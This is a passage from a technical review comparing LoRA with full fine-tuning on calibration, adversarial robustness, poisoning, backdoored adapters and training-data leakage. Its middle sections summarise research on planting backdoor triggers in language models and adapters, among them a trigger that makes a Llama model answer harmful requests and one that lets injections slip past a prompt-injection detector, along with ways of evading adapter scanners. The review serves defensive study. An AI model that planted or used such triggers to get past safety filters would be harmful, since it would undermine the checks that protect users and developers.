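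These results don't contradict the image study, because that study followed the same model through training, while Alderete and colleagues compared small trained models with a large prompted one. A small model can outperform a large one on familiar data by learning patterns specific to one collection. The small models may, for example, have learned to label too many prompts unsafe. Unsafe prompts made up 59.1% of the training data but 52.8% of the test data, partly because the released training set repeats 3,363 of them. Moving the cut-off between safe and unsafe would not bring the classifiers with an added label layer level with the large model on the other content-safety collections, because they also ranked those prompts less well.

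### Training for robustness on purpose

Li and colleagues measured robustness as a side effect, since none of their models had been trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training alters images at each update to fool the current model, then trains the model on those images with their correct labels. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training works as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

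They first compared ordinary and adversarially trained image models and found especially large differences in the layer-normalisation parameters, which LoRA leaves frozen. Their method therefore puts a trainable normalisation step, LN, in front of LoRA's two matrices. A layer's output becomes

Wx + BA·LN(x)

The method adds these modules to attention, the feed-forward networks, the first layer (which turns image patches into vectors) and the final classification layer. The normalisation depends on each input, so users can't merge the update into the weights.

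The table shows results for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks, and each pixel could change by at most 8/255.

| Training | Trained parameters | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not given |
| Adversarial, full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 82.8% | 52.9% | 48.3% | 11.2 |
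| Adversarial, LoRA | 4.72 million | 84.1% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 8.1 |
| Adversarial, FullLoRA | 4.85 million | 87.2% | 51.5% | 47.0% | 8.4 |

In the first row, an ordinarily trained model gets nothing right under the stronger attack. The earlier comparison by Li and colleagues allowed changes only one-eighth as large, and even then robustness on Caltech-256 peaked at 25%. Any robustness a tuning method provides without adversarial training is therefore unlikely to protect a deployed system. Adversarial training does protect it to some extent, but lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 to 16 points here.

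LoRA also falls short of full fine-tuning in every adversarial test of this kind that Yuan and colleagues ran. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.4% with full fine-tuning, 45.2% with FullLoRA and 42.3% with plain LoRA. On CIFAR-10, raising FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 64 increased its accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.1% to 47.1%. These models were being trained to resist attacks, so the shortfall looks like another case of LoRA learning less and is weak evidence about side effects. FullLoRA's higher accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images may also reflect a different balance between accuracy on such images and resistance to attacks.

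FullLoRA trains about 6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but still takes 75% as long. Creating the attacks probably takes much of that time, because it requires running the whole network even when most of it is frozen.

Neddo and colleagues use LoRA to patch traffic-sign classifiers against attacks. They train one adapter for each newly discovered type of attack and add it to the earlier ones. This improved accuracy on altered images by up to 24% while training 99.7% fewer parameters than retraining the whole model would. But the training images come from attacks on the unpatched model, and an attacker with access to the patched model could compute new altered images against it.

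### Why small datasets produce overconfidence

A wrong answer to an ordinary question does less damage if the model has low confidence in it, but fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make models confident even when they are wrong. The usual loss for one answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps raising p long after the model has the answer right. With few examples and many passes, the model can become almost certain of every training answer, and it is then just as confident on new questions, which it often gets wrong.

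Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on six sets of common-sense questions. One of them, ARC-Challenge, has about 1,100 training questions. After 5,000 updates on four questions each, or about 18 passes through the data, the model answered 66.3% of the test questions correctly, with a calibration error of 31 percentage points. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97%. With the same number of updates, more training data lowered the error, from 31.2 points on the small version of the Winogrande dataset to 23.0 on the medium version.

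### Remedies, and how much they help

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Laplace-LoRA, starts from a LoRA model that has finished training. A small dataset leaves many settings of the LoRA parameters almost equally plausible, but ordinary training keeps only one. Laplace-LoRA estimates the range of plausible settings from how sharply the loss curves around the trained values. It treats the parameters as following a bell curve with covariance

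Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F measures the curvature, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how close to zero we expect the parameters to be before seeing any data. For a single parameter with λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01, so the data determine its value precisely. A curvature of 0 gives a variance of 1, the same as with no data.

The model then averages its predictions over this range. If three plausible settings give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.73. The full covariance matrix for about 6 million LoRA parameters would be far too large to store, so the method approximates it one layer at a time. This adds 1% to 5% to memory use.

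*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, DALorRA, which treats LoRA's update as a sum of r rank-1 pieces and learns a probability of switching each piece on. At test time, it draws ten random combinations of pieces and averages their predictions. DALorRA needs only 520 extra parameters and trained faster than LoRA in the paper's tests, but evaluation on Winogrande-small took almost eight times as long.

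The table gives calibration error in percentage points. The Llama 2 figures come from Yang and colleagues and the Llama 3.1 figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Questions | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 2, Laplace-LoRA | Llama 3.1, LoRA | Llama 3.1, Laplace-LoRA | Llama 3.1, DALorRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 31.2 | 2.1 | 17.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 | 7.4 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
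| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy hardly changed with either remedy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that another method in this family cut calibration error by up to 84%, using about 1.2 times the training resources of LoRA.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler remedy, gets most of the benefit. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If two options differ by 4 in raw score, the model gives the better one a probability of 0.98, and dividing by 4 lowers this to 0.73 without changing the answer. The user chooses the constant using questions held back from training. When Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for this, temperature scaling cut the calibration error on Winogrande-small from 30.8 to 12.8 points,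 and Laplace-LoRA cut it to 7.8. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better, cutting the error from 26.1 to 4.6 points, while Laplace-LoRA cut it to 7.5.

Much of the calibration error returns under distribution shift. Yang and colleagues took the model they had tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on law. Its calibration error was 35.2 points with ordinary LoRA and 24.7 with Laplace-LoRA. On college physics, Zhang and colleagues measured 38.4 points with LoRA, 13.2 with Laplace-LoRA and 15.5 with DALorRA. A user who checks calibration only on familiar questions could badly overestimate how far to trust the model on other questions.

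### Is LoRA the cause?

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. Their results show that LoRA models are often overconfident and that the remedies help, but fully fine-tuned models might have been at least as overconfident. Ding, Liu and colleagues did make this comparison in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), the fairness study described earlier, and found the two kinds of model about equally well calibrated.

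Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on six language tasks, using RoBERTa-large. LoRA had the lower calibration error on four tasks and full fine-tuning on two, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The clearest exception was judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, where the error was 0.036 with LoRA and 0.072 with full fine-tuning.

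*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) also found that full fine-tuning produced a more confident model than LoRA. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average probability of the model's chosen answer was 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 0.76 after LoRA at rank 4. However, Steele used the same learning rate for both, so the LoRA model had probably just learned less. Greater confidence is also not a problem if the model is right more often.

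*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence* tested the opposite suspicion, that LoRA undertrains a model and so leaves it unable to tell what it knows.

*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning in four pairings of language model and question set. Calibration error fell in two pairings and stayed level or rose in the other two, remaining above 0.50 in all four. Full fine-tuning also did not beat LoRA at answering questions from memory, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the results on that task, although the researchers tried only one training configuration.

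## What happens when training data or a shared adapter has been tampered with?

Attackers can tamper with a model by corrupting its training data or publishing a harmful adapter file. In direct comparisons, LoRA learned backdoors somewhat less readily than full fine-tuning but was much worse at removing a backdoor already in the base model. Results are mixed on whether LoRA is more or less robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning.

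Untargeted poisoning corrupts training examples, for instance by mislabeling them, to make the model worse in general. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. On other inputs the model works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on tampered data

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on BERT-large, using six yes-or-no language tasks from GLUE. They gave LoRA a rank of 8 and the usual tenfold higher learning rate, and ran each experiment five times.

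Flipping the labels of randomly chosen training examples, a form of untargeted poisoning, reduced accuracy more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the gap grew as more labels were flipped. The gap was small on film reviews (SST-2) and larger on QNLI and QQP, two tasks about questions.

In the backdoor tests, a trigger was added to some training examples, which were all given the same label. Resistance was measured as accuracy on test examples containing the trigger, so higher scores are better. LoRA scored up to 30% higher than full fine-tuning on SST-2 and QQP, and about the same on CoLA, a grammar task. The table shows four other kinds of backdoor. A model that always predicted the trigger's label would score about 51%.

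| Kind of backdoor | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Poisoned examples keep correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Trigger in the writing style | 75.3% | 85.5% |

LoRA's advantage is substantial in only two rows. With the trigger in the instruction, both models obeyed it almost every time.

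The researchers also tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Alpaca after poisoning 2% of the data so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. Three kinds of backdoor succeeded in 87% to 93% of cases with full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% with LoRA, often enough to be dangerous with either method. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 99 prompts, which would make the gaps between the two methods 6, 4 and 2 prompts, too few to rule out chance.

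### The kernel and geometry argument

Liang and colleagues explain their results with a theory about how training on one example affects a model's output on another. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. For inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

Here ∇F(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the trained parameters. A training step on x′ also changes the output for x if K is large, but a small step leaves that output unchanged if K is zero.

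For a single layer with one output, full fine-tuning has output w · x and gradient x, so the kernel is x · x′. LoRA has output w · x + BAx. At its first step only B changes, and the gradient for B is Ax. The kernel is then (Ax) · (Ax′), or xᵀAᵀAx′, so differences between inputs that A maps to zero have no effect on training.

The rank r limits how many directions A responds to, and the variance σ² of A's random starting values determines how strongly it responds. In a layer of width n, AᵀA has r directions with a strength (eigenvalue) of about nσ² and a strength of zero in all the others. Standard LoRA software sets σ² to 1/(3n), which gives a strength of about 1/3. At rank 8 and BERT-large's width of 1,024, LoRA starts with 8 directions at a strength of about 1/3, compared with 1,024 directions at a strength of 1 for full fine-tuning.

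Information geometry turns this into a measure of how complex the model's possible changes are. It uses the Fisher information, a matrix of gradient products that describes how sensitive the loss is to changes in the parameters. One way to summarise the matrix's eigenvalues λ is the Rényi entropy:

H_q = ln(Σ λᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

The number q determines how much the larger eigenvalues count. At q = 0, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of directions with nonzero strength. For the layer above, that is ln 8 ≈ 2.1 with LoRA and ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 with full fine-tuning.

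A backdoor needs an update that changes the output for triggered inputs without changing it for other inputs. Liang and colleagues argue that LoRA leaves less room for such an update because it restricts updates to a few directions. The same restriction would make wrong labels more damaging, because the updates they cause overlap more with those from correct labels.

The theory assumes an extremely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training, a rank no higher than the layer's width, and a starting variance below 1/n. The main proof also assumes that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer, though the researchers extend it to all linear layers. They prove that LoRA's kernel is smaller, but they link this to the two kinds of attack only informally. In their tests, a smaller starting variance improved resistance to backdoors, as predicted, but hardly affected untargeted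 poisoning. They suggest this is because the kernel changes during real training.

### Conflicting results on wrong labels

*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) found that LoRA was more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning. One task was sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. With 60% of the training labels wrong, LoRA's accuracy peaked at 81.9% and full fine-tuning's at 78.2%. Over the last few passes through the data, LoRA averaged 77.5% and full fine-tuning 58.5%. PEFT models had trouble memorising the wrong labels, which protected them, but those labels also interfered with learning the correct ones.

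The length of training may explain the conflict. Liang and colleagues trained on at most 80,000 examples (10,000 updates of 8 examples each), which is less than one pass through QNLI (about 105,000) or QQP (about 364,000), where LoRA did clearly worse. A model has little chance to memorise wrong labels if each example appears at most once, so full fine-tuning may have avoided the damage that Kim and colleagues observed late in training.

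*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) offers a theory of why low rank could help when some labels are wrong. A rank-r update to a d × k matrix has r(d + k − r) independently adjustable numbers. For a 768 × 768 matrix at rank 8, that is 12,224, and with many more training examples than this, the update can't fit every possible set of labels. Raising the rank reduces underfitting but leaves more capacity to memorise wrong labels. On a news-sorting task with 30% wrong labels, a rank of about 8 worked best among the six tested, which ranged from 2 to 64. Steele did not test full fine-tuning for comparison.

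### Is the lowest adequate rank the safest?

Liang and colleagues advise users worried about backdoors to set the rank as low as their task allows. An experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) supports this advice. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect prompt injections, which are texts written to override a language model's instructions. With the same amount of poisoned data, the trigger got 53% of injections past the detector at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Ordinary accuracy was 95% to 97% at all three ranks.

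But a low rank made wrong labels more damaging in Liang and colleagues' own tests. On SST-2, models trained on poisoned data did much worse below about rank 16, while models trained on clean data did equally well at every rank from 4 to 512. Someone who uses clean data to find the lowest adequate rank could therefore pick one that fails when some labels are wrong. On harder tasks, such as the programming instructions discussed earlier, a low rank underfits even with clean data.

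The effect of rank is also uncertain because Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for high-rank LoRA than for low-rank LoRA. The lower rate may have helped high-rank models resist wrong labels. It probably doesn't explain why they were more vulnerable to backdoors, since slower learning should have weakened the backdoors too. A trigger that works half the time is still dangerous, so lowering the rank doesn't remove the need to check the data.

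### Backdoors already in the base model

Sometimes the base model has a backdoor and the user's data is clean. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and Llama models, two kinds of trigger and three tasks. After LoRA training on clean data, the trigger still worked in 84% to 100% of cases in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. Full fine-tuning lowered this to under 80% in ten combinations but left it at 90% or more in the other eight.

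LoRA can leave a model more vulnerable to a backdoor trigger than full fine-tuning does, even when the two are about equally accurate. On film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, RoBERTa reached 95.7% accuracy with LoRA and 95.4% with full fine-tuning, but the trigger worked 99.7% of the time after LoRA and 13.8% after full fine-tuning. This fits the prediction that a restricted update preserves the base model's faults.

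Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure to remove backdoors more to weak updates than to low rank. In their simplified model, an update can overcome the backdoor only if its largest singular value is big enough relative to that of the base weights. Multiplying a finished LoRA update by a large enough constant disabled the trigger, but a factor of 128 also reduced ordinary accuracy. RoRA, their modified LoRA, strengthens the update and steers it away from the base model's main directions. It worked well on film reviews, but on the grammar task one trigger still succeeded 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

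### A trusted base model with an untrusted adapter

Users can verify that their base model is genuine, but this doesn't protect them from a tampered adapter. In Lelle's tests, a clean adapter scored 95.7% on ordinary prompts and one with a fully working backdoor scored 94.8%. A developer who installed the backdoored one as a security filter would have no reason to suspect that anyone who knew the trigger could get past it.

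*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* points out that adapters circulate without any institutional review. It also describes how researchers added backdoors to six public adapters without their original training data. A copy of a reputable adapter may therefore be unsafe even if the original is safe. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), the main model-sharing communities generally have no dedicated checks for backdoors in LoRA files.

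Combining adapters makes testing harder because the network is nonlinear, so the combined behaviour isn't the sum of the separate behaviours. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far more than most users would test. An attacker can also use merging to spread a backdoor widely, a threat that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reviews.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes that common merging methods aim to preserve task skills, not safety, although merging can also improve safety. For example, *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) combines a task adapter with one trained for safety. Merging also makes it harder to trace bad behaviour to a particular adapter's provider, a drawback *Compress then Merge* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

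### How well do checks work?

One approach is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) does this using a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The classifier was 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of backdoor it was trained on. When trained on one kind and tested on another, it was only 50% to 64% accurate in 11 of 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Training on three kinds raised accuracy on a fourth to between 90% and 95%. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters failed completely on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Base models with different dimensions also need a new classifier.

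Sun and colleagues also tested adapters that an attacker had altered to avoid detection, assuming the attacker could train an identical classifier. They conclude that evasion badly damages the adapter. However, in one test, altered adapters escaped detection every time, kept 96.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the trigger still worked in about 46% of cases.

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 public adapters contain a backdoor, and a check catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones.

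*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes screening adapters with statistics computed directly from their weights, hypothesizing that a backdoor changes the geometry of the update. Lelle's results suggest that a statistic that works for one base model may fail for another. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a simple measure of the weights ranked every backdoored adapter above every clean one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one only 65% of the time.

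Lelle's other check ran the adapter on prompts with various added phrases and looked for unusual changes in its answers. This check carried over better to other models. It caught all 30 backdoored adapters when some phrases resembled the trigger, and 25 or 26 when none did. It raised no false alarms, but Lelle tested only four clean adapters and had set the threshold using those same four. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, no false alarms in four tests would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 50%.

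Examining behaviour also worked better than examining weights in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), where a language model reviewed 48 backdoored and 48 clean LoRA adapters. It flagged none of them when given a one-page summary of the weight changes, but flagged 41 backdoored adapters and one clean one when given a comparison of outputs. The summary was partly unsuited to these adapters because one of its tables covered only the feed-forward networks, and the adapters changed only attention.

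If a check finds a backdoor, the safest response is usually to discard the adapter, but Sun and colleagues tried to repair one. Their Llama 2 model classified film reviews with 96.9% accuracy, and the trigger worked every time. More training on clean reviews reduced the trigger's success to 9.8% and accuracy to 93.9%. Fine-mixing, which also blends in weights from the original pretrained model, reduced the trigger's success to 7.2% and kept accuracy at 96.1%. DPO eliminated the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 64.6%.

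## Do these methods leak less of the training data?

Models tuned with LoRA usually leak less of their training data than fully fine-tuned models, and in some tests far less. This is partly because the LoRA models have also learned less. In the best comparison at similar accuracy, LoRA models still leaked less. But they do leak, and an ordinary adapter file can hold megabytes of information about the training records.

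In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. In extraction, the attacker tries to make the model output training text that they don't have, or have only in part.

### The base model as a reference

The simplest membership attack, which looks only at the tuned model's loss, is misled by records that are easy to predict anyway. An attacker who has the base model can correct for this by running the record through both models:

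score = loss under the base model − loss under the tuned model

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on a standard consent form from 1.0 to 0.9, and on an unusual clinical note from 3.0 to 2.2. Subtracting the tuned loss from the base loss gives the note a score of 0.8 and the form a score of 0.1, so the note is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data. The tuned loss alone would point to the form, because it doesn't account for how easy the form was to predict before fine-tuning.

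A LoRA adapter can't run without its base model, which publishers usually name alongside it. Attackers can therefore use the base model as a good reference. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) added a correction based on this reference to five existing attacks and tested fifteen attacks in total. They tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with rank-4 LoRA on news classification, chat conversations and medical exam questions, making three passes through 8,000 or 10,000 examples.

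They scored the attacks by AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest AUC was 0.775, for an attack on Llama 2 tuned on the medical questions. That attack compares the probability of each of a record's least probable tokens with those of the alternatives. Without the correction based on the base model, its AUC was 0.689. The correction helped most attacks, but some only slightly. For the simple loss attack on the same model, it raised the AUC from 0.600 to 0.609.

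This refutes the idea that LoRA hides its training data because it trains so few parameters. But AUC averages over all thresholds, and Ran and colleagues don't report how many records an attacker could identify at a low false positive rate. They also didn't test any fully fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether LoRA leaks less.

### From 82.6% to 1.5% on GPT-2

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) provides the most dramatic evidence in LoRA's favour. Its attack, EZ-MIA, also uses the base model, but considers only the tokens that the tuned model gets wrong, meaning that the model gives some other token the highest probability.

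Those tokens are informative because each training update raises the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. A token with a probability of 0.10 therefore gets a push 18 times as large as one with a probability of 0.95. Text outside the training set gets no direct push. EZ-MIA compares the log-probabilities of the informative tokens under the two models and divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. If two tokens rose by 0.6 and 0.3 and two others fell by 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

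The researchers trained three models on 10,000 sequences of news text from XSum, each 128 tokens long, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at rank 16. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate and the AUC.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AUC, full | AUC, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.835 |
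| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.999 | 0.840 |

The comparison probably exaggerates LoRA's contribution. Ilić and colleagues list the same learning rate, 0.0001, for every model in their table of settings, though the table omits the GPT-2 LoRA run. As explained earlier, a shared rate can suit at most one of the two methods. The researchers also don't report how well each model learned to predict new articles. GPT-2 with LoRA leaked hardly more than the 1% expected from guessing, but it may have changed very little during fine-tuning. They did keep the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, which limits overfitting but doesn't make the two methods equally good at the task.

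The training data can matter as much as the method. On AG News, a set of short news items, EZ-MIA identified 46.7% of the training records of a LoRA-tuned Llama 2 at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 39.4% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it still identified 14.6% of the Llama model's training records. If half of the candidate records were in the training data, an attacker could be about 99% sure that a record flagged at this lower rate was one of them.

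Measured leakage also depends on the strength of the attack. The best earlier attack found only 15.8% of the same Llama 2 model's records at 1% false positives. Someone auditing the adapter with that attack would have concluded that it leaked a third as much.

LoRA's advantage shrank as the models grew, from a factor of 55 on GPT-2 to 6 on Llama 2. But at a fixed rank, larger models also have more trained parameters. Ran and colleagues kept the number of trained parameters roughly constant and found that the risk rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters, then fell.

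### Copied text

To study extraction, Wang and Li tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 could not have seen in pretraining, making ten passes through the data. They then had each model write 1,000 samples from a prompt that contained only the start-of-text marker, and checked the samples with a plagiarism detector that looks for exact copies, paraphrases and borrowed ideas.

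Fully fine-tuned models copied more when they were larger and when the training data contained more repeats. With each paper repeated 20 times, the detector found paraphrased training text in over half the samples from the smallest model. LoRA models copied almost nothing at any size or level of repetition.

However, Wang and Li report one learning rate, 0.0002, for all methods, and full fine-tuning had the highest task scores. They also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, where it learns less. The attack is weak too, because it uses an empty prompt, and a model that has changed little from its base tends to continue an empty prompt with general text, whatever it has stored about particular papers. An attacker who already has the first page of a document can extract more.

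Wang and Li also tried a looser measure, the similarity in meaning between each sample and the closest training text, and counted scores above 0.8 as close matches. Few LoRA samples scored that high, including fewer than five from Llama 3.1 8B. But when they tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical dialogues with LoRA, its median similarity fell below the base model's. The measure evidently picks up general resemblance as well as memorised content, so small differences in it mean little.

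### Comparisons at similar performance

These experiments don't show whether LoRA protects the training records or just learns less overall. The SOFT experiments by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, don't show this either, because LoRA performed significantly worse in them.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, report both leakage and performance at several ranks. They observe that fine-tuning makes a few specialised words much easier to predict, in both training records and new ones, and that these words dominate an average over the whole text. Their attack therefore slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text and measures the share of windows in which the tuned model has a lower loss than the base model. If the loss falls by 5.0 on one token and rises by 0.1 on each of the next three, the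 average shows a large improvement even though the loss rose on three of the four tokens, whereas the size of the one large drop doesn't affect a count.

They tuned Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy, an educational website. The last column of the table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 3.49 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.49 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

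| Training | Parameters trained | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.75% | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.38% | 0.698 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.19% | 0.634 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.09% | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

Each cut in rank reduced leakage but also made the model worse at its task, and no LoRA model performed as well as the fully fine-tuned one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA's protection comes with a slight loss of utility, and they cite recent work indicating that LoRA is not a robust defence when models are strictly matched in utility. Their experiment could be extended to check this by stopping full fine-tuning early, at a perplexity of 3.77, and measuring its leakage. This would show how much of the gap to rank 64 is due to LoRA.

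The best evidence at similar accuracy comes from *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025). In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging weight updates without sharing their data. The researchers simulated three participants, each with a different set of medical questions and answers. They added 1,304 medical records describing 296 patients to this data, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they gave the model between 10 and 500 tokens from a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly.

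With the learning rate tuned for every model, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on medical question benchmarks, but LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning. The benefit appeared in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and also when one party trained on all the data pooled together, but it was smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B. Repeated records and longer prompts raised memorisation considerably. LoRA did not eliminate memorisation. In the tests with pooled data, even the lowest memorisation score was more than ten times the score before fine-tuning.

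This is a much fairer test than using one shared learning rate, but the models were matched only on the medical questions. The LoRA models may have learned the questions equally well and the patient records less well. A hospital would want that if the records had been included by accident. If it wanted the model to learn from the records, accuracy on exam questions would be a poor measure of how much less the model had learned with LoRA. Bossy and colleagues also compared the models after the same number of training rounds, whereas a developer might have stopped full fine-tuning sooner.

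Ding and colleagues matched the training loss instead and found no consistent difference in membership inference, though their attack may have hidden an advantage for LoRA. The two results are compatible. At the same accuracy on new data, a LoRA model may fit its training records less closely and so leak less about them. Little of this advantage seems to remain once the fit to those records is also equal.

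### Output layers, prompts and scaling vectors

Training fewer parameters does not always reduce leakage. According to Wang and Li, a 2022 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues compared models at the same perplexity and found the most memorisation when only the head was tuned. The head is the final layer, which turns a model's internal state into token probabilities. Full fine-tuning and bottleneck adapters leaked less, at about the same level. Wang and Li's own head-tuned models copied almost nothing. The findings are hard to compare because the earlier study used membership inference and another leakage measure, while Wang and Li looked for plagiarism and trained the last two transformer layers along with the head.

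Prompt-based methods seem to leak little, but there is less evidence about them. Ran and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on AG News using LoRA, IA3 and prompt tuning, then attacked each tuned model. The best attack AUC was 0.765 for LoRA (about 10 million trained parameters), 0.551 for IA3 (1.5 million) and 0.546 for prompt tuning (82,000). They don't report how well the IA3 and prompt-tuned models performed, so the low AUCs could reflect weak learning. Hou and colleagues compared LoRA with prompt-based tuning in 2025 but, as Bossy and colleagues point out, did not include full fine-tuning.

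Versions of LoRA differ less. On the medical questions, the best AUC was 0.775 for ordinary LoRA, 0.783 for DoRA and 0.751 for 4-bit QLoRA. DoRA and QLoRA both had a slightly higher loss on new questions than ordinary LoRA.

### How many bits an adapter can store

An attack can miss some of what a model has memorized. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information an adapter can hold. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

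If the tuned model gives a whole sequence the probability p, an efficient code based on the model needs −log₂ p bits to write that sequence down. The stored information is the saving:

stored bits = max(0, 704 − (−log₂ p))

If the code needs 200 bits for a training sequence, the adapter has stored 504 bits about it. Tan and colleagues added up the savings over all training sequences and repeated the measurement with larger datasets until the total stopped growing. On random sequences the model had never seen, they measured less than 0.25 bits of storage per sequence, as expected.

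The table shows results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 updates. The totals multiply the two columns before them.

| What training changes | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full fine-tuning) | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.75 million |
| All matrices, LoRA rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| Feed-forward matrices, LoRA rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
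| Attention matrices, LoRA rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| All matrices, LoRA rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| 190 prompt vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

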